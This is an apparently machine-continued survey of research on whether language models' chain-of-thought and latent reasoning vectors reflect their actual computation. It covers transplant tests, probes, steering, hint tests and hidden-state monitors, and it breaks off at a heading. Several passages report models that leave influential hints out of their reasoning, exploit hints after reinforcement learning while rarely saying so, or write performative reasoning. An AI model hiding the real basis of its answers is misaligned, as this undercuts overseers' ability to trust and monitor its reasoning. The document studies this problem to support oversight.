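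The transplants are the weakest part of the case. Chang and colleagues say that the vectors transfer a reasoning plan, because the effect was toward the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, but random shifts would go that way about half the time. Transplanting the vectors left the answer unchanged in 97.5% of cases, whereas transplanting a written chain changed it in 95.0%.

They also used edits of this kind to improve accuracy by up to 1.8 points. The largest gain took the eight-billion-parameter Qwen version of Coconut from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K, or about 24 more questions answered correctly. They describe that edit as pushing towards the correct answer, which a user would not know in advance. A gain of this size is real but modest evidence that the vectors affect the answer.

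### Giving a model the vectors for a different problem

A transplant test is better when researchers can predict exactly what the new answer should be. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos designed such a test. They changed one number in a question, saved the model's vectors for the changed version, and inserted them while the model answered the original.

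Suppose Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in three years. The steps are 9×2=18 and 18+3=21. In the twin, Ann is 8, which gives 8×2=16 and 16+3=19. If the model reads the original question but receives the twin's vectors, an answer of 19 means it followed the vectors, and 21 means it followed the question. The table gives the results for 824 pairs, using the one-billion-parameter Llama model.

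| Method | Kept the original answer | Neither | Followed the vectors | Followed, when the model could solve both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.2% | 2.5% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| CODI | 19.8% | 48.4% | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| Coconut | 29.5% | 63.2% | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 8.7% | 51.6% | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 15.0% | 47.7% | 37.3% | 76.1% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because a model that cannot solve the twin problem has no correct reasoning to transplant. In that column, CODI's answers usually follow the transplanted vectors, while Coconut's usually do not.

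Ouali and colleagues propose FLaRe, in which one network learns to compress a written solution into eight vectors. Given a new question, another network gradually refines random noise into such a set of vectors, then answers from them. A separate decoder turns the vectors back into equations without seeing the question. The second stage of training, on the model's own successful attempts, raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1% but made it follow its vectors less often.

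Ouali and colleagues then combined decoding with the transplant, which none of the other studies did as directly. They used the pairs in which the changed number alters an intermediate result, such as the 18 that becomes 16, and checked whether the decoded vectors showed the twin's values.

| Method | Decoded vectors showed the twin's values | Answer followed the twin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
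| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

Coconut's vectors often showed a value that did not determine the answer. But with CODI, the readout missed the value responsible in about 60% of the cases where the transplanted vectors changed the answer as predicted. A readout that kept more than the top token might have found some of these values.

FLaRe did much better, but its decoder is a three-billion-parameter language model. The decoder's solutions are right 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the model's own answers, so the decoder must sometimes correct errors in the vectors. FLaRe also refines all eight vectors together, so the order of the equations in the decoded text doesn't show the order in which the model worked them out.

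### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current models are more interpretable than people had assumed, and Chang and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning can be both interpreted and controlled. Aswal and colleagues want researchers to treat thought vectors as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". The results differ less than these positions suggest.

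The choice of task explains much of the disagreement among these findings. The sceptical findings are clearest on ProsQA, where every study that removed the vectors found that Coconut and CODI performed almost as well without them. The encouraging findings come mainly from arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report both kinds, but they decoded chains only for the task on which the vectors mattered.

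The base model also matters. When Aswal and colleagues removed all the vectors from the GPT-2 version of Coconut, its arithmetic score fell by 28 points. Removing them from Chang and colleagues' larger models changed only about one answer in ten. Li and colleagues likewise found that larger models reacted less. Ouali and colleagues tested the same Llama version of Coconut that had lost only 5.8 points when Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced its vectors with averages. Its poor result in the twin test is therefore unsurprising, and the GPT-2 version might well have done better.

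The results also depend on the measure. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the top ten tokens, allowed numbers from the question, and found a reference chain in that Llama model's vectors for at least 65% of its correct answers. Ouali and colleagues accepted only the top token and found every intermediate result in order for only 19.1% of all questions. The choice of intervention matters too. With GPT-2, CODI lost 16 points when Aswal and colleagues removed its vectors and 31.5 when Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced them with averages, perhaps because average vectors mislead the model, whereas without vectors it can still work from the question.

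The twin test deserves the most weight because it alone predicts a specific wrong answer from a specific change in the reasoning. On that evidence, CODI's vectors carry much of its arithmetic, but a vocabulary readout shows only part of what they carry.

### Whether one vector holds several paths

Hao and colleagues proposed that a thought vector could hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain has to choose one at a time. On ProsQA, they measured the probability that Coconut assigned to each category it might visit next, and found that it was spread over several candidates after the first vector and more concentrated after the second. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch of a network one level at a time. If they are right, a vector does not correspond to a single written step.

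In theory, a single hidden vector can represent several points at once. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues described weights that make the i-th vector the average of all the points reachable in i moves. Zhu's team then trained a two-layer model from scratch and found that its vectors were more similar to reachable points than to unreachable ones.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe dispute that Coconut does this when it starts from a pretrained model. The candidate with the highest probability after the first vector is the model's final answer, so the answer seems to be fixed by then and the model doesn't seem to be exploring. They also point out that Hao and colleagues let the model continue in writing after a few vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe believe that if the model had been made to answer immediately, it would have given the same answer without any vectors.

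Aswal and colleagues' controls further weaken the search interpretation. The model with fixed tokens fed no vectors back, yet its probability concentrated on the right candidates, as Coconut's did. Coconut with mixed stages showed the opposite pattern, even though it fed its vectors back. On arithmetic, few hidden states in any of the models decoded to two or more intermediate results.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary of their results, models trained from scratch to use latent reasoning carry out a parallel search on ProsQA, but pretrained language models that learn latent reasoning afterwards do not. Nobody has yet shown whether the from-scratch result holds for models with more than two layers.

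Li and colleagues may have found several paths in pretrained models. They took yes-or-no questions to which a model gave different answers on different attempts, and scored each vector by the probability of the less likely answer. The model's own output favoured one answer from the start, but a probe on the vectors gave substantial probability to both until the last step. They interpreted this as competition between the two answers. However, a probe would also give middling probabilities if the vector contained little information about either answer, so the result does not establish that the answers were competing.

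If a vector held several solutions, disturbing it slightly should sometimes produce a different one. Ouali and colleagues added random noise to the vectors and drew 16 answers per GSM8K question. The share of questions with at least one correct answer was at most five percentage points above the model's normal accuracy, and CODI failed all 16 attempts on about half of the questions it got wrong. FLaRe, which starts each attempt from new noise, gained 14.7 to 16.6 points when the researchers read its answers through the decoder. Its answers vary because it produces different vectors on different attempts, so each set of vectors could still describe a single solution.

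## Whether ordinary language models compute what each written step says

Researchers need a decoder to compare thought vectors or loop iterations with text. Most language models instead write their reasoning steps as text, and each token they write becomes part of their input. But the model computes each token in its layers, and that computation may differ from the method the text describes.

In a strict match for (7+5)×2−4, the model would add 7 and 5 when it writes 12, then retrieve that 12 and double it when it writes 24. Studies of hidden states have found such computations, but they have also found models that compute results in other ways or reach an answer before writing the steps that supposedly lead to it.

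### Retrieving earlier results

Some of the best evidence for a match comes from attention heads. In 2024, Cabannes and colleagues described "iteration heads", which appear when a transformer learns to write out its steps. According to Pan and colleagues, such a head attends to the model's earlier output and carries the latest result forward. In a counting task, it attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5". A similar head in the running example would fetch the written 12 so that later layers could double it, which would make the text part of the computation.

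Other researchers have found hidden states that track a model's progress. According to Pan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a model must update a state step by step. They found that particular neurons in the later layers corresponded to particular states, and that the set of active neurons changed with each written step. Rai and Yao (2024) found neurons in Llama-2 that hold partial results, such as the carried digit in a sum.

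In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model could still track state when some written steps were missing or wrong. This makes the model more reliable, but it is evidence against a strict match between written and internal steps, because the hidden state can be right where the text is wrong. Pan and colleagues also describe a study of Llama-2 by Dutta and colleagues (2024), in which the model followed the written steps while also working toward an answer directly from the question. The two computations merged in later layers.

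### Several routes to one sum

The best-known example of parallel routes comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59. The paper broke the model's activity down into features, which are internal units that respond to recognisable things such as numbers ending in 6, and measured how strongly each feature affected the others.

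One route estimates the size of the total, treating the problem as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and arriving at about 92. Another route handles only the last digits, where features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The computations they had traced did not use this method. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from text written by people, and separately learned to do it.

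This is strong evidence that a model can misdescribe its own method. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model gave the explanation after the answer and so could not have used it to reach the answer. The written step "36+59=95" would be accurate, since the model did compute 95 from those two numbers. Only smaller steps, such as "carry the 1", would not match the computation. If the model wrote those smaller steps before answering, it might compute the sum differently, because it could use the 15 it had written for 6+9.

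*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points to another case in the Anthropic study that is more directly relevant to written reasoning. In that case, the model had a chain of thought available but took its answer straight from the prompt.

### Tokens that mean nothing

Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve some problems by writing only dots, an extreme case of text that does not describe the computation. Teaching the models to use the dots required specially designed training examples, so the result does not suggest that ordinary models treat their words as filler.

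According to Pan and colleagues, Bharadwaj (2024) replaced a model's written steps with placeholders and found that the deeper layers still encoded the missing steps. A vocabulary readout could recover them, so the internal steps matched a solution that the model never displayed.

Researchers can investigate whether a model uses the meaning of an ordinary chain of thought by looking for the answer in the model's hidden states before it writes the steps.

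### Predicting the answer before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before the reasoning began, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". From 500 examples per task they computed

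w = μ_yes − μ_no,

where μ_yes is the average hidden state in cases where the model went on to answer yes, and μ_no is the average where it went on to answer no. The more closely a new state points in the direction w, the more strongly this probe predicts a yes.

The probes scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social questions for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. The probes did worst on logic, which was also where the models generally gained most from writing out their reasoning.

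Cox and colleagues also replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis in one test and altered it to imply the wrong answer in another. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The last two columns come from 50 questions per task that the model had originally answered correctly.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
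|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social questions | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

In the sport results, the probe could predict most of the model's answers in advance, yet removing the reasoning changed half of them, so a predictable answer can still depend on the reasoning. On anachronisms, the model hardly ever needed its reasoning, but it usually followed misleading reasoning when given some, so the text could still overturn its early answer.

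### Steering the answer

To find out whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden state at one layer for every token after the prompt:

x̃_t = x_t + αw.

A positive α pushes the answer towards yes and a negative α towards no. Adding the scaled direction changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same length, especially in the larger models. In one example, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi, but after the direction was added, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In another, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

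Cox and colleagues call the first kind of response confabulation and the second non-entailment. They argue that the limes case is evidence that the answer does not come from the written reasoning, because the reasoning stayed correct while the answer changed. But they steered the model during both the reasoning and the answer, so the steering may have changed the answer tokens directly. They acknowledge this and suggest a future test that stops the steering before the answer.

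Many of the steered responses were also incoherent, so the steering evidently did more than switch a stored answer from yes to no. A language model classified a random sample of 200. It found that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, and it classed 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. When it judged the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

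The probe may not have found a stored answer. When Cox and colleagues applied the vocabulary readout to w, they mostly got general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. A model that has detected an iPhone in a sentence about the Second World War has the main fact it needs, whether or not it has computed an answer.

These findings also may not extend to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. In a smaller test on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probes scored much lower on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, steering along w changed only slightly more answers than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of their answers in the text.

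### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers through the chains of thought of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems.

Three methods estimated the model's final answer at each point in the reasoning. The first was a probe that read the hidden states of all the tokens so far. The second, called forced answering, cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option. In the third, another language model read the text so far and reported which option it indicated, or that it indicated none yet.

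Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so information about the answer is not equally available at every position. Probes that combined many tokens did far better. On MMLU-Redux, these probes and forced answering both predicted the final answer accurately from the beginning of the reasoning, while reading the text did not reveal it until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved together.

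Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by comparing how fast accuracy rose for the probe and for the text during the reasoning. The rates differ greatly if the text gradually reveals an answer that the probe could read from the start, and are nearly equal if the answer becomes readable from both at the same pace.

| Model and questions | Difference between probe and text | Difference between forced answers and text |
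|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In performative reasoning, the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were not. For DeepSeek-R1, this mismatch is much smaller on hard questions than on easy ones. For GPT-OSS, the mismatch on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones.

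On MMLU-Redux, a probe could read the answer earlier in the reasoning of larger DeepSeek-R1 models than in that of smaller ones. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Larger models may simply recall some answers that smaller models have to work out.

Forced answering adds to the probe's evidence by showing that the model itself can use the early information. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident also cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer. The model may still have carried out the calculations it wrote down, just as a person who knows that 12×12 is 144 can still check it by adding 120 and 24.

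Boppana and colleagues also looked at points where a model changes course, for example by writing that it should reconsider. These points appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially at some stage, which suggests that the written doubt reflects real uncertainty. But they got inconsistent results when they checked whether the written and internal changes happened at the same point, which a match between individual steps would require.

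### Corrupting a single step

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested steps one at a time. They changed a step such as 15×2=30 to 15×2=32, deleted everything after it, and measured how much less the model favoured the correct answer. Their confidence measure, LD, is the score of the correct answer token minus the score of its strongest rival, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. The effect of an error is

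NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

A result of 100 means the correct answer lost its whole lead, and a negative result means the error made the model more confident in that answer. The researchers used 100 problems for each of three tasks.

On GSM8K, the average was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA's logic puzzles, Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly but averaged −52.5, so corrupting its reasoning increased its confidence. The other two models averaged 20.6 and 84.3, though the paper's text and table differ on which model got which average. Models can evidently depend on their written steps for arithmetic and still do well on logic puzzles without them.

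Ye and colleagues also propose a "reasoning horizon", a point 70% to 85% of the way through a chain after which steps contribute little. The evidence is mixed. On PrOntoQA, errors had their greatest effect at the last of 16 steps in both Llama and DeepSeek, so there was no final stretch of steps that contributed little. On GSM8K, the greatest effect came at step 5 or 6, but the paper gives the total number of steps as six in one place and eight in another.

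Deleting the steps after an edit also makes edits at different positions hard to compare. Changing 7+5=12 to 7+5=13 and deleting the rest removes two later steps as well as the correct 12. Changing 24−4=20 to 24−4=21 removes only the correct 20, which the model can still calculate from the 24 on the previous line. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could mean that the earlier steps were already sufficient. They also score only the first token of multi-token answers, which can miss an error in a later digit.

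One of their probing results complements the studies of state tracking. They gave Gemma strings of brackets and asked for the next closing bracket, which requires keeping count of how many are open. A probe could read that count from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, but the model failed to use this information and answered none of the questions correctly.

### Which steps change the outcome

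Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance without introducing errors. They stopped a model before a step, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the step included. If s is the text so far and a is the step, its importance is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the share of continuations that reach the original answer without the step in place, and Q(s, a) is the share with it. The method observes only outputs, but it gives a standard against which to judge whether readers can pick out the steps that matter.

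In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first, a suggestion to check the problem setup, did not change the chance of reaching the original answer. The second, a doubt about the coordinates of one point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were rare, making up only 1.8% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote on their main test set of mathematics problems with its extended reasoning mode off.

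They then asked language models to identify these steps from the text. Untrained judges did poorly, and even the best scored far below the maximum that random variation in the measurements would allow. Judges trained on examples did better, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

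The model may still use the other 98% of steps. Suppose a model always solves (7+5)×2−4 correctly. It reaches 20 in all 50 continuations from any point, so every step has an importance of zero, even if the model calculates 24 from the 12 it has written. Du and colleagues make the same point about steps that are logically necessary but predictable. Their measure identifies steps that were uncertain beforehand. Editing the 12 would test whether the model uses it.

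Du and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen3-1.7B's extended reasoning mode leaves more problems "effectively solved before the response begins" seems too strong. With the mode on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. But each continuation contains a full chain of thought, so a high score at the start could equally come from a model that reliably solves the problem by writing out its steps. Boppana and colleagues' forced answers are better evidence of early knowledge because they prevent further reasoning.

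### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal features when they answered a question directly and when they answered after a chain of thought. They examined features at the answer position in five models, using four sets of questions. To extract the features, they used sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept.

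Between 33% and 75% of the features were common to both answers. To see whether the shared ones mattered, they removed them from the hidden state and measured the fall in the answer's probability,

Δp = P(answer | original state) − P(answer | state without shared features).

Removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most active features. Removing random features that appeared in only one of the two cases had almost no effect. The shared features therefore drive the answer whether or not the model has written out its reasoning.

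The amount of overlap, however, was only weakly related to the size of this effect. A case with above-average overlap was only 8% more likely than usual to have an above-average effect. In some cases, features with a large effect corresponded to nothing in the chain of thought. On a question about preserving Chinese folk art, the shared features included ones for Chinese names, cultural terms, exam-style text and translation into English.

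Wang and colleagues interpret a larger Δp as greater faithfulness, but they studied only questions to which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. If the model could already produce the answer and the chain of thought had no effect on it, the same features should drive the answer in both cases, and Δp could be high. The experiment therefore shows that the two answers have a common basis, but not that the written steps contributed to either answer or that the model computed each step as written.

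### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from hidden states

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the computation through the whole chain. They used the Jacobian readout that Wang and Reid had applied to looped models. It estimates what an intermediate state will lead a model to write. Their method, VERITAS, divides each chain into five parts and finds words whose directions in the hidden states distinguish faithful chains from unfaithful ones. A simple classifier then judges whether a new chain is faithful, based on the strength of those words at each layer and how that strength changes.

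Across five datasets, the VERITAS classifier averaged 74.9% with hidden states from Qwen3 and 73.7% with hidden states from Llama 3.1, where 50% is chance. The best competing methods averaged 65.5% and 64.4%, and a small language model that judged the text alone averaged about 54%. VERITAS scored highest on BonaFide, a collection of answers that followed a misleading hint (85% to 88%), and lowest on a set of biomedical questions (62% to 64%).

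These are good results for a detector, but they are not direct evidence of how the models produced the chains. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the others. The researchers then fed the finished text to Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and recorded those two models' hidden states. VERITAS therefore mostly measured how one model represents another model's writing.

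On BonaFide, the classifier plausibly detected wording that acknowledges the hint. The dataset labels a chain faithful if its text acknowledges the hint, and the words that best identified faithful chains included "text", "provided" and "statement", which a writer might well use to refer to something in the prompt. The classifier also kept 88% to 90% of its performance on datasets it had not trained on, which suggests that it learned something general about faithful-looking text. Researchers would have to record the hidden states of the model that wrote each chain, as it was writing, to learn whether the same signals reveal a mismatch between writing and computation.

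### Turning hidden states into sentences

A single word from a readout describes only a small part of what a hidden state contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to get a fuller description. The method trains two language-model modules together, one to turn a hidden state into text and the other to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. It requires no examples of correct explanations.

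The reconstruction favors text that includes whatever distinguishes one state from another, but a successful reconstruction does not guarantee that every sentence is true. The describing module might add a plausible but false detail, or the two modules might come to rely on wording that means something different to a human reader. SIM-CoT's decoder poses a similar risk because it can supply parts of a step that the thought vector does not contain.

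Simpler readouts are improving too. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined the Jacobian readout by grouping the states at each layer, estimating a separate conversion for each group, and largely discarding those that gave poor results. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

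Anthropic is giving such methods more attention partly because it worries that written reasoning will become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete explanation of how neural networks work, but it now prioritizes safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, including monitors that examine hidden states directly.

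Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. The team also helps investigate incidents of unwanted behaviour, which often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

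## Behavioural tests of what written reasoning leaves out

Outside researchers cannot see the hidden states of most commercial models, so they often test written reasoning through behaviour alone. They change the prompt or the chain of thought, run the model again and compare the results. These tests can show that an answer does not depend on the written steps, which is relevant to the use requirement, or that it depends on something missing from those steps, which is relevant to completeness. They cannot reveal what happens inside the network.

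### Two designs from 2023

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced biased prompts, which include something that should not affect the answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. They checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these additions shifted models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' chains of thought did not mention the additions.

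The online commentary *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the prompt could affect the answer only through the written steps, similar steps should lead to the same answer. Turpin and colleagues compared cases in which the steps were roughly alike but the answers changed with the bias in the prompt, so some of the bias's influence seemed to bypass the text. But because the steps were only roughly alike, the bias could also have affected the answers by changing what the model wrote.

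Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought instead. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and had Claude models answer from the altered text. If a researcher deletes everything after 7+5=12 in the running example and the model still answers 20, the model did not need to write the later steps. Lanham and colleagues found that models depended on their chains much more on some tasks than on others. Ye and colleagues' corrupted steps and Boppana and colleagues' forced answers are later versions of this design.

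Dependence on the text is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues found that, within one family of models, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its chain more than both smaller and larger ones. Even if every step in its chain is accurate, a large model may ignore the chain on an easy problem because it can solve the problem without it. The title of a later replication, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggests a similar concern.

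### How a hint test works

Researchers have since developed biased prompts into a standard hint test. Young applied it to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The researcher picks one of the three wrong options at random and adds a hint that points to it.
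3. The model answers again.
4. The hint counts as influential if the new answer matches the hint and differs from the first answer.
5. For influential hints only, a judge reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers).

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning for 30 of those 40, the score is 75%. The other 60 answers don't count because the hint didn't influence them, so the model had nothing to disclose.

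Five of Young's hints added a claim to the prompt: that a Stanford professor favoured the target option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that the question's data tags listed it as the answer, that an automated grader expected it, or that someone had found it through unauthorised access to the answer key. A sixth hint only reordered the options so that the target came first. It changed few answers, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five hints influenced 10,276 answers.

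A changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, then answered 16 of those correctly the second time. In a test whose hints point to correct answers, these 16 would look like cases where the model used the hint without saying so. Young's design is less vulnerable to this error because each hint points to one particular wrong option and the models ran without random sampling.

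### Results from reasoning models

Anthropic published the best-known hint study in 2025. Young reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The Anthropic researchers also trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, in settings where exploiting a hint earned more reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

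Young's models acknowledged the hints more often, in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ and OLMo-3.1-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Young attributes the differences mainly to training methods. This is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

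DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Whether a hint is harmful or helpful can have an even larger effect. Young reports that, in Cornish and Rogers (2025), the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

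### How the judge affects the score

Young scored every influenced answer in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If nothing matched, a panel of three other language models judged the reasoning.

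| Hint | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automated grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All text hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is widest for the professor hint. A model might write that the professor favours B, say it will work out the answer independently, and then reach B through a dubious argument. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence might not. A reader of the chain would know about the hint but not that it decided the answer. Completeness requires the chain to show that influence, so Claude's stricter criterion is more relevant here.

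The models' rankings change considerably between the two methods, although Young writes that they are stable. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place with Claude as judge to first with the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1's score rises from 74.8% to 94.8%. Such scores can show that models often omit an influence, but they are a poor basis for choosing between models.

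### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Reasoning models usually produce a chain of thought and then a separate, shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both parts for words associated with each hint. The table covers 10,506 answers that followed a hint, including those from the reordering test.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of answers |
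|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed most of the mentions. The share of cases with a mention only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint-related word, although 93% of its chains did.

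These figures probably overstate how often models admit an influence in their reasoning. The search terms included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a chain of several thousand tokens may contain for other reasons. Hints about the model's own earlier answer had the highest share of reasoning-only mentions, at 72.2%, and "consistent" was one of the search terms for them. Claude found that the reasoning depended on these hints in only 35.5% of cases.

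Young proposes that the gap between reasoning and answers is a by-product of training. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave anything that looks suspicious out of the answer but keep it in the reasoning, where it is useful. Young did not test this explanation. A short answer may also omit the hint simply because it omits most of the reasoning.

### How an unmentioned hint can work through the text

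A model can leave a hint out of its written reasoning and still get its answer from the written steps. Suppose a user suggests that (7+5)×2−4 is 30, and the model writes 7+5=17, 17×2=34 and 34−4=30. The suggestion presumably caused the error in the first step, but the model may then have calculated 30 from the written 17. If so, the hint affected the answer through the written steps.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) provides evidence that some of a hint's effect on the answer can pass through the chain of thought even when the chain does not mention the hint. It uses causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. The paper cautions that an absence of hint words does not prove a chain unfaithful, but it does not claim that all chains are faithful. It also criticises hint tests for assuming that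 a model's computation can be described as a step-by-step narrative.

The commentary *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a chain of thought generates information that a model cannot get from the prompt in a single forward pass. A hint is already in the prompt, so the model can use it through attention and has little reason to copy it into the text.

Whether the 17 makes the chain unfaithful depends on the definition. It does under the definition used by Barez and colleagues, who require the text to disclose every critical cause of the answer. Under step matching, the chain could meet the requirements for order, content and use, because the model computes each written result and relies on it. It would fail the completeness requirement, because a reader could not tell why 7+5 became 17.

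### Reversing the question

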